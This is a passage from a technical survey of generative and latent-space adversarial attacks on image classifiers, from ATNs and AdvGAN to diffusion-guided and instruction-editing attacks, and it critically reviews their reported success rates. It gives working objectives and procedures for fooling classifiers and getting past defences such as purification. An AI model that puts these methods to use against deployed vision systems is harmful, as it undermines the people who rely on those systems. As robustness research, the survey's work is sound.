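The ATNs also received the hidden activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer as input. These activations are "latent" in a looser sense, but adding them changed success rates by at most about 6 points.

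### Transfer between classifiers

An ATN had a success rate of 82.5% against the classifier it was trained on, but only 15.7%, 16.1%, 7.7% and 28.9% against four others. (The caption names the second architecture in the table above, but the figures match the third.) The 15.7% was for a classifier that differed from the original target only in its initial weights. Success here means getting the intended label, so these rates exclude images that the other classifiers mistook for a third digit.

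The reranking function may be partly responsible. It requires only a narrow lead over the original class, which a small difference between two classifiers could easily reverse. When transfer succeeded, the original class still ranked second 82% to 89% of the time.

Training one ATN against three classifiers at once improved its transfer to other classifiers. With β = 0.005, its success rates were 93.6%, 88.1% and 82.7% on the three it was trained against, and 34.7% and 64.1% on two others, compared with 15.7% and 28.9% on those two for the single-classifier ATN. Part of the gain could come from larger changes to the images, since three classifier losses may outweigh the same similarity penalty. But this probably doesn't explain all of it, because raising β to 0.010, which favours similarity, slightly improved transfer, to 37.9% and 70.2%.

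### ATNs on ImageNet

The ImageNet target was Inception ResNet v2, a strong classifier at the time, with an error rate of 19.9%. Baluja and Fischer trained 20 ATNs, five designs for each of four target classes, and tested each on 1,000 validation images. Training lasted only 6,400 steps, about a tenth of one pass through the training set.

The autoencoding ATNs made the classifier output the target label for 56.6% to 92.1% of the images. The perturbation ATNs succeeded on 43.2% to 85.6% when the target was binoculars, soccer ball or zebra, but on at most 0.2% when it was volcano. That failure is odd because the researchers had chosen the training settings using only the volcano target.

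The autoencoding ATNs smoothed away fine detail and replaced some of it with patterns that affected the classifier. For example, a few orange specks on a dog's face made the classifier label the photograph "volcano". The perturbation ATNs mostly ignored their input and added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, usually near the edges or corners. One design drew a faint soccer ball on all of them. In that case, training had found a single perturbation for all images, which is even less like searching separately for each image.

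### AdvGAN

Xiao and colleagues call their method AdvGAN. Its generator G takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). A discriminator D receives both real images and perturbed ones and learns to tell them apart. The full objective is

ℒ = ℒ_adv + α · ℒ_GAN + β · ℒ_hinge

with three losses:

- ℒ_adv = E ℓ(x + G(x), t), where ℓ is the classifier's loss for the target label t. It falls as the classifier becomes more inclined to give that label.
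- ℒ_GAN = E log D(x) + E log(1 − D(x + G(x))). This is the usual GAN game, with perturbed images in place of generated ones.
- ℒ_hinge = E max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c). It penalises a perturbation only when its L2 norm is greater than c.

AdvGAN's generator takes an image as input, not a random code, and outputs a pixel-space perturbation that the attack adds to that image. Because the attack modifies the original image instead of reconstructing it, there is no reconstruction error, and the results aren't limited to images that a decoder could generate.

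An ablation on MNIST compared three objectives under the same pixel limit of 0.3. The success rate was 86.2% with the classifier loss and a plain penalty on the perturbation's norm, 91.1% when the hinge loss replaced the plain penalty, and 98.3% when the discriminator was also added. The first increase makes sense because a plain penalty discourages even small perturbations that the limit permits. The second is more surprising because the discriminator is meant to make images realistic. Xiao and colleagues describe the first objective as similar to Baluja and Fischer's, but it has no reranking function, so the result is not a direct comparison with an ATN.

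They also attacked Inception v3 with 100 ImageNet-style photographs, choosing a random target class for each and limiting the change to each pixel to 0.01. All 100 attacks succeeded. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who saw each adversarial image beside its original picked the adversarial one as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 comparisons, about what guessing would give. Most attacks would produce perturbations that are hard to see under such a tight limit, so the study is weak evidence that the discriminator made the images more realistic.

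### Static and dynamic distillation

Training AdvGAN requires the classifier's gradients, which a black-box attacker does not have. Xiao and colleagues therefore train a surrogate f to imitate the black-box classifier b. In static distillation, the attacker queries b on a set of ordinary images, trains f to give the same outputs, and then trains AdvGAN against f. However, f may disagree with b on adversarial images, where agreement matters most, because it was trained only on ordinary ones.

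Dynamic distillation repeats two steps:

1. Keep the surrogate fixed and update AdvGAN's generator and discriminator against it.
2. Query b on the new adversarial images, then update the surrogate to match b on both those images and the ordinary ones.

The difference in success rates was large:

| Black-box classifier | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
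| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

Static distillation worked best on model C, probably because the surrogate had the same architecture. An attacker who does not know the target's architecture should expect results closer to those in the other rows.

In one sense this attack still depends on transferability, although Xiao and colleagues say it does not. The generator learns from the surrogate's gradients, and the attacker then uses the generator's images against a different network. Dynamic distillation corrects the surrogate on the images the generator currently produces, but this requires a new round of queries at every iteration, which could be difficult if a service limits or monitors queries.

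### The MNIST challenge and other defences

The abstract of the AdvGAN paper reports first place in a public MNIST black-box challenge "with 92.76% accuracy". This is the defended classifier's accuracy on the attacked images, not the attack's success rate, so a lower number is better for the attacker. The classifier, an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, was wrong on the other 7.24% of images, including some that it would have misclassified without any attack. If its clean accuracy was 98.4%, the figure Song and colleagues give for the network, the attack succeeded on only about 6% of the images the classifier had labelled correctly.

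AdvGAN, trained with access to the classifier, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 88.93%. In the same comparison, accuracy was 93.66% under PGD and 91.69% under a per-image optimisation attack. Mądry and colleagues had already reported 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, so AdvGAN was about equal to the best earlier result.

Xiao and colleagues also tested defences that the attacker did not know about. They trained AdvGAN against undefended networks, then tested its images on adversarially trained versions. Only 5.6% to 18.7% of the attacks succeeded on MNIST, and 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN still did better than FGSM and the optimisation attack in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

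### Auxiliary training

In the fourth paper on the list, Zhang and colleagues instead want a classifier that copes with ordinary image corruption, such as noise and blur, without losing accuracy on clean images. Adding corrupted images to the training set improves accuracy on corrupted images but often reduces it on clean ones.

The method makes corrupted copies of the training images in four ways: Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, rotation, and changes in contrast and brightness. All the images pass through the same convolutional layers, which end in several separate classifiers. The primary classifier trains only on clean images, and each auxiliary classifier trains on one kind of corruption. A KL term keeps the auxiliary classifiers' predictions close to the primary classifier's. The network also normalises clean and corrupted images separately, so that corrupted images do not distort the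 statistics it uses for clean ones. In a second stage, an L2 penalty pulls the weights of all the classifiers together. The auxiliary classifiers then become redundant, and only the primary one is used.

For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 94.75% to 96.02%, whereas ordinary training on the corrupted images lowered it to 93.53%. Zhang and colleagues measure robustness by corruption error, the network's error rate on corrupted images as a percentage of that of AlexNet, an older network. Corruption error fell from 85.91 with standard training to 57.01, compared with 60.03 for ordinary training on corrupted images. On ImageNet the accuracy gains were smaller, at 0.73 points for ResNet-18 and 0.97 for ResNet-34. Some of the robustness gain is expected, because the benchmark includes noise and blur like those used in training. But ResNet-34's error score also fell from 85 to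 75 for snow and from 81 to 70 for fog, neither of which was used in training.

The paper uses adversarial examples only in a side experiment, which trained the primary classifier on ordinary PGD images. The classifier's accuracy under an L∞ PGD attack was 46.45%, compared with 43.52% for standard adversarial training. The method includes no generative model, but its theoretical argument treats a corrupted image as a small change to the network's hidden activations. That may be why Yüksel and colleagues listed it with the latent attacks, or the reference may be a mistake.

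### A latent space of perturbations

*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to a latent method. Its generator turns a random code z of ten numbers, each between −1 and 1, into a perturbation for a 224-by-224 colour photograph. The generator never receives the photograph. It learns universal perturbations, each meant to change the label of most images without changing any pixel by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale.

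The design resembles a GAN in which the frozen target classifier takes the discriminator's place. Training uses two losses. The fooling loss is

L_f = −log(1 − q′_c)

where c is the classifier's original label for an image and q′_c is its probability for that label after the perturbation. The loss is large when the classifier keeps its original answer. By itself it might lead the generator to produce the same perturbation for every code, so a diversity loss adds two different perturbations to the same image and rewards a large distance between the classifier's outputs.

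Mopuri and colleagues trained each generator on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, then measured the fooling rate, the share of 50,000 validation images whose predicted label changed. Against the classifier used in training, the average rate ranged from 77.6% for VGG-16 to 96.4% for CaffeNet. An earlier method that finds one universal perturbation at a time did worse on five of the six networks compared. Against classifiers not used in training, the rates ranged from 47% to 81%.

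These transfer rates aren't directly comparable with the ATNs' much lower ones. The fooling rate counts any change of label, even to a correct one, while an ATN succeeded only if the classifier gave its image one specific label.

Mopuri and colleagues explored the space of codes by generating perturbations at ten points on a straight line between two random codes. The patterns changed gradually, as expected, since a network of this kind is a continuous function of its input. The fooling rate against ResNet-152 stayed high along the whole line, which is more informative because it suggests that the network learned to turn the codes between those two into working perturbations as well.

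The generator therefore has a latent space, but it is a space of perturbations. Changing the code changes the texture added to a photograph, but cannot turn a face or make a 7 lean. The attack does not search this space. Almost any code should work, so the attacker draws one at random. Giving the diversity loss more weight makes the perturbations more varied but less successful. For ResNet-50, multiplying the weight by 100 raised the number of labels that made up 95% of the predictions from 253 to 348, and lowered the fooling rate from 89.0% to 76.3%.

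### A generator without a pixel bound

Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, set out to remove the pixel budget. Their generator encodes an image and decodes an altered version, and no fixed limit applies to the change. Its loss is

ℒ_G = 0.1 · CE(D(G(x)), t) + 0.9 · ‖x − G(x)‖₁

where CE is cross-entropy and t is the target label. The second term still penalises pixel changes and has nine times the weight of the first, so a soft pixel constraint remains. For a new image, the trained generator needs only one forward pass and searches no codes.

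The more serious difficulty is the network D. It serves as both the discriminator and the classifier under attack, and it trains along with the generator:

ℒ_D = 0.5 · CE(D(x), y) + 0.5 · CE(D(G(x)), t)

The first term trains the classifier to label real images correctly, and the second trains it to give generated images the wrong label. Because the two networks cooperate, the generator only needs to leave a mark on its images that the classifier can detect. This resembles planting a backdoor, where an attacker trains a classifier to give a chosen label to any image with a secret mark. The success rates, about 93% for targeted attacks on MNIST and 86% on CIFAR-10, are therefore little evidence of faults in a classifier that someone else has trained.

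The joint training also seems to have reduced the classifiers' accuracy. In the targeted MNIST experiments, they correctly classified 88.8% of the original images on average, and only 54.1% when the target was 6. A classifier trained for the comparison method, without the second term, reached 98.9%.

That comparison method is closer to a latent search than the main one. Shukla and Banerjee trained an autoencoder together with a layer that classifies its codes. They moved an image's code step by step towards the edge of its class's region, or towards the centre of a target class, until the label changed. They worked in a two-dimensional projection of the codes to simplify the geometry. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 49.4% of MNIST images on average, with rates from 0.4% for the digit 3 to 100% for the digit 2. The jointly trained generator averaged 90.8%, but only its classifier was trained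 to help its attacks succeed, so the gap is not evidence that searching codes is the weaker approach.

### What each method optimises

| Method | Quantity optimised | Variable | When | Work for a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Wrong label, with the code kept near its starting point | Latent code | For each generated image | 100 to 500 gradient steps per start |
| Yüksel and colleagues | Classifier's loss on the decoded image | Change to the latent code | For each image | A few gradient steps |
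| Baluja and Fischer | Reranked classifier output and distance from the original | Weights of the ATN | Once, in training | One forward pass |
| Xiao and colleagues | Target label, realism and size of the perturbation | Weights of the generator and discriminator, plus the surrogate in a black-box attack | Once, in training | One forward pass |
| Mopuri and colleagues | Changed label and variety of perturbations | Weights of the generator | Once, in training | Draw a random code and add the resulting perturbation |
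| Shukla and Banerjee, main method | Target label and distance from the original | Weights of the generator and of the classifier itself | Once, in training | One forward pass |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct labels on clean and corrupted images | Weights of the classifier | Once, in training | None: it is a training method |

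## What have diffusion models changed?

Diffusion models have extended latent attacks from digits and small faces to ordinary photographs. Stutz and colleagues had to train a VAE-GAN for every class they attacked, on images no larger than 56 by 48 pixels. BigGAN could generate all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but it had no encoder. A pretrained model such as Stable Diffusion can encode almost any photograph and generate new ones from a text prompt, and the attacker does not have to train anything.

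### Two places to perturb a diffusion model

A latent diffusion model combines an autoencoder with a denoising network. In Stable Diffusion, the autoencoder turns a 256-by-256 photograph into a code z₀, a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers at each position. The code has 4,096 numbers, while the photograph has 196,608 pixel values.

The denoising network learns which codes are likely. Training mixes the code of a real image with noise,

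z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t goes from 0 to T. The network learns to predict the noise from z_t and a text prompt. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise z_T, removes some of the predicted noise at each step until it reaches a clean code, and decodes that code.

An attacker can change a photograph's code z₀ and decode the result, which uses only the autoencoder. The attacker can also alter the starting noise or the intermediate codes and let the remaining denoising steps act on the altered values.

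The first kind of attack gives less reason to believe that the image stays on the data manifold. A grid of 4,096 numbers allows far more freedom than the ten numbers in a digit's code, and the decoder turns unlikely codes into images too. The denoising network could correct an unlikely code, but this attack doesn't use it.

### Latent Transfer Attack

Latent Transfer Attack, which Shaar and colleagues released as a preprint in March 2026, changes the autoencoder's code. For an image x with label y, it looks for the code z that maximises

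(1/4) Σₖ ℒ(f(tₖ(dec(z))), y) − 10 · (1/n) Σᵢ max(|dec(z)ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε, 0)

The first term is the surrogate's average loss over four random transformations tₖ. The second is the soft pixel penalty, averaged over all n pixel values, with ε = 16/255. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Encode x to get z₀, and start from z = z₀.
2. Decode z. Make four copies of the image, each resized to between 224 and 288 pixels and cropped near the centre with a shift of up to 8 pixels.
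3. Compute the objective and update z using Adam, with a learning rate of 0.1.
4. After every tenth update, blur the accumulated change z − z₀ with a small Gaussian filter.
5. Stop after 150 updates and decode z.

Averaging the loss over random transformations is called expectation over transformations. The decoder produces images of 256 by 256 pixels, but most ImageNet classifiers expect 224 by 224, so the images have to be resized. Without the averaging, the attack might find a change that works for one way of resizing but fails for another.

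The test used 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs and nine classifiers. These are the success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, averaged within each group:

| Attack | Four other convolutional networks | Four transformers | All nine, including the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Transfer Attack | 90.9% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 83.9% |
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 83.4% |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 51.1% |

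BFA and P2FA are recent pixel-space attacks that use the surrogate's hidden activations, and DiffAttack is an earlier diffusion method. Shaar and colleagues name P2FA, at 83.4%, as the best baseline. They report 82.7% for BFA, but its nine results average 83.9%, which makes BFA the best baseline and reduces the lead from 6.5 points to 6.0. All of that lead comes from the transformers, which are built quite differently from the convolutional surrogate. On the other convolutional networks, both pixel attacks did slightly better.

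With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the lead was only 1.8 points, which could be chance. Shaar and colleagues used a single random seed, and sampling error alone is about one point for a success rate near 90% on 1,000 images. The 22-point lead over BFA on the transformer ViT-B/16, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, is too large to be chance.

A more serious problem is that the attacks changed the images by different amounts. The latent attack changed pixels by a root-mean-square average of about 20 on the 0–255 scale, while the six pixel-space attacks changed them by 11 to 14. The latent attack had its largest lead (98.4% against 79.3%) with VGG-16 as the surrogate, but its pixel change in that case was about 29.

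The soft penalty seems to have constrained the attack very little. When Shaar and colleagues varied ε from 4/255 to 32/255, the average success rate stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9%. They don't report the largest pixel change that the attack reached.

### Why the changes transfer

Shaar and colleagues attribute the transfer to the kind of change the decoder produces. For 100 photographs, they subtracted the original from the attacked image and used a Fourier transform to split the difference into patterns of different frequency. Low frequencies are broad patches of light or colour, and high frequencies are fine grain. The changes made by Latent Transfer Attack were more concentrated in the low frequencies than those of any baseline. Shaar and colleagues argue that low-frequency changes survive resizing and affect features that convolutional networks and transformers share.

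The concentration in low frequencies is clear enough, but it is less certain that low frequencies make the changes transfer. Part of the concentration may come from the blurring step, which removes high frequencies by design. Adding blurring to a plain latent search also lowered the average success rate from 96.8% to 82.0%. If low frequencies made the changes transfer, blurring should not have lowered the rate so much.

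The size of the change, rather than its frequency, is another possible explanation. The eight tested versions of the attack differ in whether they use random transformations, the pixel penalty and blurring. Ranking them by how much they changed the pixels gives almost the same order as ranking them by success. Random transformations added about 8 points with blurring and only about 1 point without it. Separating the effects of frequency and size would require comparing changes of equal size but different frequency.

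### Purification and visible quality

Purification defences try to clean an image before classifying it. DiffPure, for example, adds a moderate amount of noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove any adversarial change as well. Against DiffPure, Latent Transfer Attack succeeded on 63.9% of images, compared with 35.5% for DiffAttack, the best baseline. Against two other purifiers that use trained networks, it succeeded on 91.3% of images for HGD and 77.3% for NRP, compared with 77.4% and 57.7% for the best baseline.

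Broad changes to an image's colour and shape are hard for a purifier to separate from the image itself, so these results make sense. The larger pixel changes probably also helped. Against adversarially trained classifiers, the latent attack reached 57.6%, while all six pixel attacks fell between 40.9% and 44.8%. The pixel attacks have similar rates despite being very different, which suggests that these classifiers already get many clean images wrong.

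People could usually tell that Latent Transfer Attack had modified an image. Eight participants looked at single images and said whether each was original or modified. They called clean photographs original 91.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for DiffAttack's images, 19.0% for Latent Transfer Attack's, and 19.2% for those from GI-FGSM, an ordinary pixel attack. The study was small, but differences of this size leave little doubt that Latent Transfer Attack gives up visual quality to gain transfer.

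### Guidance during denoising

Changing the denoising path relies on guidance, a standard way of steering a diffusion model. Suppose the next denoising step would draw an image x from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_t². To favour images that a classifier f assigns to the label y_a, Bayes' rule multiplies the density of each candidate by the classifier's probability:

exp(−‖x − μ‖² / 2σ_t²) · p_f(y_a | x)

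Near μ, the second factor is roughly proportional to exp((x − μ) · g), where g is the gradient of log p_f(y_a | x). The product is then a normal distribution with the same variance but a mean of μ + σ_t²g. Favouring the label therefore means shifting each step by σ_t²g.

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, turned this into an attack. The diffusion model takes the true class y as its condition, and after each step the attack moves the image towards a wrong label y_a:

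x\*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + s · σ_t² · ∇ log p_f(y_a | xₜ₋₁)

The scale s sets the strength of the push and was 0.7 for ImageNet. After each complete run, the attack also computes the classifier's gradient on the finished image, adds a multiple of it to the starting noise, and denoises again. It did this up to five times for ImageNet.

Dai and colleagues argue that this is safer than changing a GAN's code. A GAN's generator is trained only on random codes and may produce poor images from altered ones, whereas a diffusion model receives many small pushes and can correct for each. Their evidence for better quality is mixed. AdvDiff's images had a lower Fréchet distance from real images than those from an attack using BigGAN (16.2 against 25.4), but the diffusion model also had a lower distance before the attack, and both attacks raised it by about 31%. AdvDiff's advantage is clearer on a measure of how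 many images look realistic, which fell from 0.94 to 0.90 for the diffusion model and from 0.95 to 0.81 for BigGAN.

AdvDiff succeeded 99.8% of the time against an undefended ResNet-50. With the DiffPure defence in place, its success rate fell to 41.6%, only slightly above the BigGAN attack's 40.1%. An untargeted version reached 75.2% but reduced image quality more. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong pixel attacks, succeeded 22.2% of the time in the same study, but Dai and colleagues warn that the two kinds of attack can't be clearly compared, because AdvDiff, unlike a pixel attack, has no original image to judge the result against.

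The derivation also assumes that the classifier's probabilities are meaningful for a half-denoised image, but ordinary classifiers are trained only on clean ones. Dai and colleagues found that this made the guidance ineffective in the early steps.

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, use the same update and add a way to keep the content of a chosen photograph. They first compute a saliency map m, which is close to 1 where the photograph most supports the classifier's score for the true class and close to 0 elsewhere. At each step they add the right amount of noise to the photograph and blend it with the image being generated:

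xₜ₋₁ = (1 − m) · x̃ₜ₋₁ + m · xʳᵉᶠₜ₋₁

Here x̃ₜ₋₁ is the image after the adversarial push and xʳᵉᶠₜ₋₁ is the noisy photograph. If the photograph shows a dog, its head might come mostly from the photograph, while the attack can change the background freely.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv's average success rate on nine other classifiers was 51.2%, compared with 49.7% for AdvDiff. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the gap was larger, 50.9% against 43.7%, but most of it came from two MLP-Mixer networks. Without those two, the averages were 42.5% and 39.8%.

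### NatADiff and the return of small perturbations

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, raise a more basic objection to this kind of guidance. They found that images generated with and without it from the same starting point hardly differed. The diffusion model pulls each image towards natural ones, and the classifier pulls it towards the nearest image with the wrong label. Regular adversarial examples lie very close to natural images, so a faint perturbation can satisfy both. If this is right, guided denoising often produces much the same result as PGD would have, but with much more computation.

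NatADiff tries to produce visible errors instead. Real photographs that fool classifiers often contain something associated with the wrong class, such as the background in which that class usually appears. The attack therefore guides the model with two prompts, one naming the true class and one naming both classes, such as "banana and burger". Writing ε(z_t) for the noise predicted without a prompt, the guided prediction is

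ε(z_t) + (1 − b) · ω · v_true + b · ρ · v_both

where v_true and v_both are the changes in the prediction that each prompt causes, ω and ρ set their strength, and b is the weight on the mixed prompt, initially 0.2. The attack also uses the classifier's gradient. To avoid showing the classifier a noisy image, it decodes the model's current estimate of the clean one. It averages the classifier's outputs over several transformed copies, which weakens the directions that lead to faint perturbations. At some steps it adds noise back and denoises again, giving the model a chance to repair damage. If the finished image doesn't get the wrong label, the attack increases b and the classifier's influence and tries again.

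With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the untargeted version succeeded on an average of 64.3% of images across eight other classifiers. Guidance by the classifier alone, as in AdvDiff, averaged 38.9%. The published averages, 68.2% and 45.7%, are higher because they include the surrogate. Each run used 2,000 generated images and took about 103 seconds per image.

Some of these errors probably have nothing to do with the attack. The published table includes error rates on clean photographs, which range from 2.9% to 10.9%, but a fairer baseline would be the error rate on images that Stable Diffusion generates without an attack. The results for plain guidance hint at that baseline. When Collins and colleagues used a large transformer as the surrogate and chose random target classes, the success rates on the eight other classifiers were all between 31.9% and 36.0%. Faint perturbations rarely transfer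 so evenly between such different networks, so many of those images were probably poor or ambiguous pictures of their class.

The mixed prompt makes errors harder to identify, since a classifier that answers "banana" for a picture of a banana and a burger has not clearly made a mistake. Collins and colleagues also acknowledge that visible artefacts inflated the success of their targeted attacks on the large transformer.

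The NatADiff paper also claims that its images resemble natural errors more closely than those made by classifier guidance alone. For targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the Fréchet distance between NatADiff's images and ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong, was 77.3, compared with 92.4 for classifier guidance alone. For untargeted attacks, which transferred best, NatADiff's images were slightly further from ImageNet-A, at 95.9 compared with 92.7.

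### Starting from a photograph

AdvDiff and NatADiff generate new images. To alter an existing image through the denoising path, an attacker needs the starting noise that would lead to that image, and usually finds it with DDIM inversion. A DDIM sampler adds no randomness during denoising, so it can run approximately in reverse, from the image's code z₀ back to a noise z_T that regenerates the image.

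DiffAttack, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), inverts a photograph in this way and changes the resulting latent values to fool a surrogate. It preserves the content by requiring the new image to stay close to the original. It also disturbs the attention maps that link parts of the image to the prompt.

Fooling a classifier conflicts with preserving the picture, because the easiest way to fool it is to damage the picture. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning. They found that even a small change to the starting noise could alter the image's content, so they deal with content before the attack.

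In the first stage, they fine-tune a small set of extra weights in the denoising network, known as a LoRA, on the single photograph under attack. The network then tends to regenerate that photograph even from altered noise. In the second stage, they keep the weights fixed and adjust the starting noise with gradient steps that raise the surrogate's loss, staying within a set distance of the original noise. Backpropagating through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so one version treats the whole chain as multiplication by a constant, and the other recomputes intermediate values as needed. To avoid overfitting to the surrogate, they mix the finished image with the model's estimates from earlier steps.

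| Method | What the attack changes | What it optimises | What preserves the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaar and colleagues | The photograph's code z₀ | Surrogate's loss under random transformations | Soft pixel penalty and blurring |
| Dai and colleagues | Intermediate images and starting noise | Probability of the target label | The class condition; there is no original |
| Huang and Tang | Intermediate images and starting noise | Probability of the target label | The class condition and an optional blended photograph |
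| DiffAttack | Latent values of an inverted photograph | Surrogate's error and disturbed attention | Closeness to the original |
| Jiang and colleagues | Starting noise of an inverted photograph | Surrogate's loss | Fine-tuning on the photograph and a limit on the noise change |
| Collins and colleagues | Intermediate codes | Probability of the target label and match to a two-class prompt | The true class in both prompts |

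### Comparing published success rates

Success rates for the same method vary a good deal from paper to paper. Each of the following figures is for attacks built on ResNet-50:

| Measured by | DiffAttack on Inception v3 | DiffAttack on ResNet-152 | AdvDiff's guidance on Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 43.9% | 21.1% | 14.9% targeted, 42.7% untargeted |
| Huang and Tang | 42.1% | not tested | 47.2% |
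| Collins and colleagues | 47.1% | 52.5% | 35.0% targeted, 42.5% untargeted |
| Shaar and colleagues | 47.0% | 51.0% | not tested |

The low figure for DiffAttack on ResNet-152 comes from Dai and colleagues, who applied the method to generated images instead of photographs. Collins and colleagues ran AdvDiff's guidance on Stable Diffusion, a different model from the one Dai and colleagues used. Results for one method differ by up to 30 points between studies, so a lead of a few points is meaningful only within a single study.

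Even within a study, the methods often solve different problems. A method that generates new images can discard difficult starting points and search for an easy one, while a method that alters a given photograph has to work with that photograph. Untargeted attacks also succeed more often than targeted ones because any wrong label counts as a success.

### Searching over editing instructions

With recent image editors, an attacker can search in a third way, by changing the text instruction and letting the model set the latent values. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, September 2026) describes a method that needs only the classifier's output scores and at most 100 queries per image.

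In each round, Gemma 4, a language model that also accepts images, looks at the photograph and proposes three edits: one to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to the material or colour of surfaces. The editor FLUX.2 carries them out, and the method scores each result by

J = (highest score for any wrong class) − (score for the true class)

which is positive when the classifier is wrong. Gemma then receives the scores and proposes more specific versions of the best edit. The method also combines edits, for example fog with a new background, and keeps a combination only if it raises J. When the classifier makes a mistake, Gemma compares the edited image with the original and rejects it if the main subject has changed or the edit looks implausible.

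On 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, the method fooled ResNet-50 on 94.1% of images, averaging 9.1 queries per success. The best of four earlier query-based attacks reached 82.6% with 4.2 queries. The gap was much wider on newer architectures. On the transformer Swin, the method succeeded on 89.3% of images, while no earlier attack exceeded 23.9%. Adversarial training did not protect against the method, which succeeded on 95.9% and 97.7% of images for two adversarially trained networks, presumably because that training covers small pixel changes and not fog or new backgrounds.

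However, the comparison with the earlier attacks is uneven, because most of them were designed to keep pixel changes within a norm limit, while the new method can replace everything behind the subject. A limit of 100 queries also favours a search over a few dozen plausible edits. The results were less impressive against methods with similar freedom. When Song, Go and Jung tested images made using the network ConvNeXt on ConvNeXt itself and ten other classifiers, the average success rate was 56.9%, compared with 76.3% for DiffAttack, which had access to ConvNeXt's gradients.

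Instructions can be reused in a way that perturbations and codes cannot. For each of 430 classes, the researchers applied instructions that had worked on one photograph, unchanged, to 50 new photographs of the same class. With instructions found using Swin, the eleven classifiers mislabelled an average of 43.4% of the edited images. That figure appears to include photographs that a classifier would have mislabelled before any edit. A version without the structured search produced errors on 31.1%, so the search accounts for about 12 points. The results still suggest that some edits expose a weakness in how a classifier handles a whole class and not just one picture.

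All of this depends on the edited images keeping their true labels. Gemma both proposes the edits and judges whether they preserve the subject, so an error in interpreting an image could affect both steps. The study included no human check of the labels.

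## When is a misclassified generated image a real classifier error?

Researchers usually count a generated image as a success when the classifier's label differs from the intended one. This is correct only if the image still shows the intended class, which nobody knows until someone looks at it. A test needs a correct answer to compare with, and a newly generated image does not come with one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

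### Four misleading successes

Suppose an attack starts from a handwritten 3 and the classifier labels the result "8". The attack may have exposed a real fault, but there are four other possibilities:

| What happened | Example | Check that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The image crossed into another class | The loops of the 3 have closed, and it is now an 8 | People label the image without knowing the intended class |
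| The image is ambiguous or belongs to no class | It looks half like a 3 and half like an 8, or like a scribble | Several people label it, with "none" as an option |
| The image carries a generator artefact | People read a 3, but the decoder has left a faint grid that no scanned digit has | Error rates on plain reconstructions and on random latent changes of equal size; distance or likelihood measures |
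| The classifier was already wrong | The plain reconstruction of the 3 already gets the label "8" | The classifier labels every reconstruction before the attack |

Without a "none" option, people have to label a scribble as some digit, and they may happen to choose the intended one. Song and colleagues offered a "none" option. Human labels do little to identify images with artefacts, because people can usually read a digit through a faint pattern. Similarly, a person could have sorted many of Stutz and colleagues' CelebA faces into male and female even though the faces were unrealistic.

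For the random comparison, the researcher draws a random direction in the latent space, scales it to the length of the attack's change, adds it to the original code, then decodes and classifies the result. If random changes cause nearly as many errors as the attack, the classifier often misclassifies decoded images in general, and the search adds little. A low error rate under random changes doesn't rule out artefacts, though, since the search may have found the few codes at which the decoder fails.

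### A worked count

In a hypothetical example, an attack generates one image from each of 1,000 starting images, and the classifier mislabels 800 of them. The apparent success rate is 80%.

1. The classifier had already mislabelled 100 of the 800 before any perturbation. That leaves 700.
2. People look at the 700 and find that 150 no longer show the intended class. That leaves 550.

So the attack accounts for 550 errors. If the classifier labelled the other 900 starting images correctly, the attack succeeded on 550 of 900, or 61%. Some of the 550 may still depend on artefacts, because neither step removes them.

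Labelling a random sample of the 700 images is cheaper than labelling them all, but less precise. If people labelled 100 and found that 79 kept their class, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points, so the estimate for all 700 would range from roughly 500 to 610 errors.

Published success rates sometimes include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Upadhyay and Mukherjee attacked every SVHN test image and reported about 80% success, but their target classifier was only 86.45% accurate on the original images. If the images it already got wrong stayed wrong, the attack succeeded on about 77% of those it had labelled correctly.

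That correction is small, but a poor decoder can make it much larger. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) encoded and decoded 100 ImageNet photographs of teddy bears with a VAE, and the classifier labelled only 14 of the reconstructions correctly. They discarded the other 86. If they had counted those as successes, an attack would have had an 86% success rate before it changed anything.

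### What people saw in generated test images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image can be unrealistic, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog may still clearly show a dog. Its label can also differ from the original.

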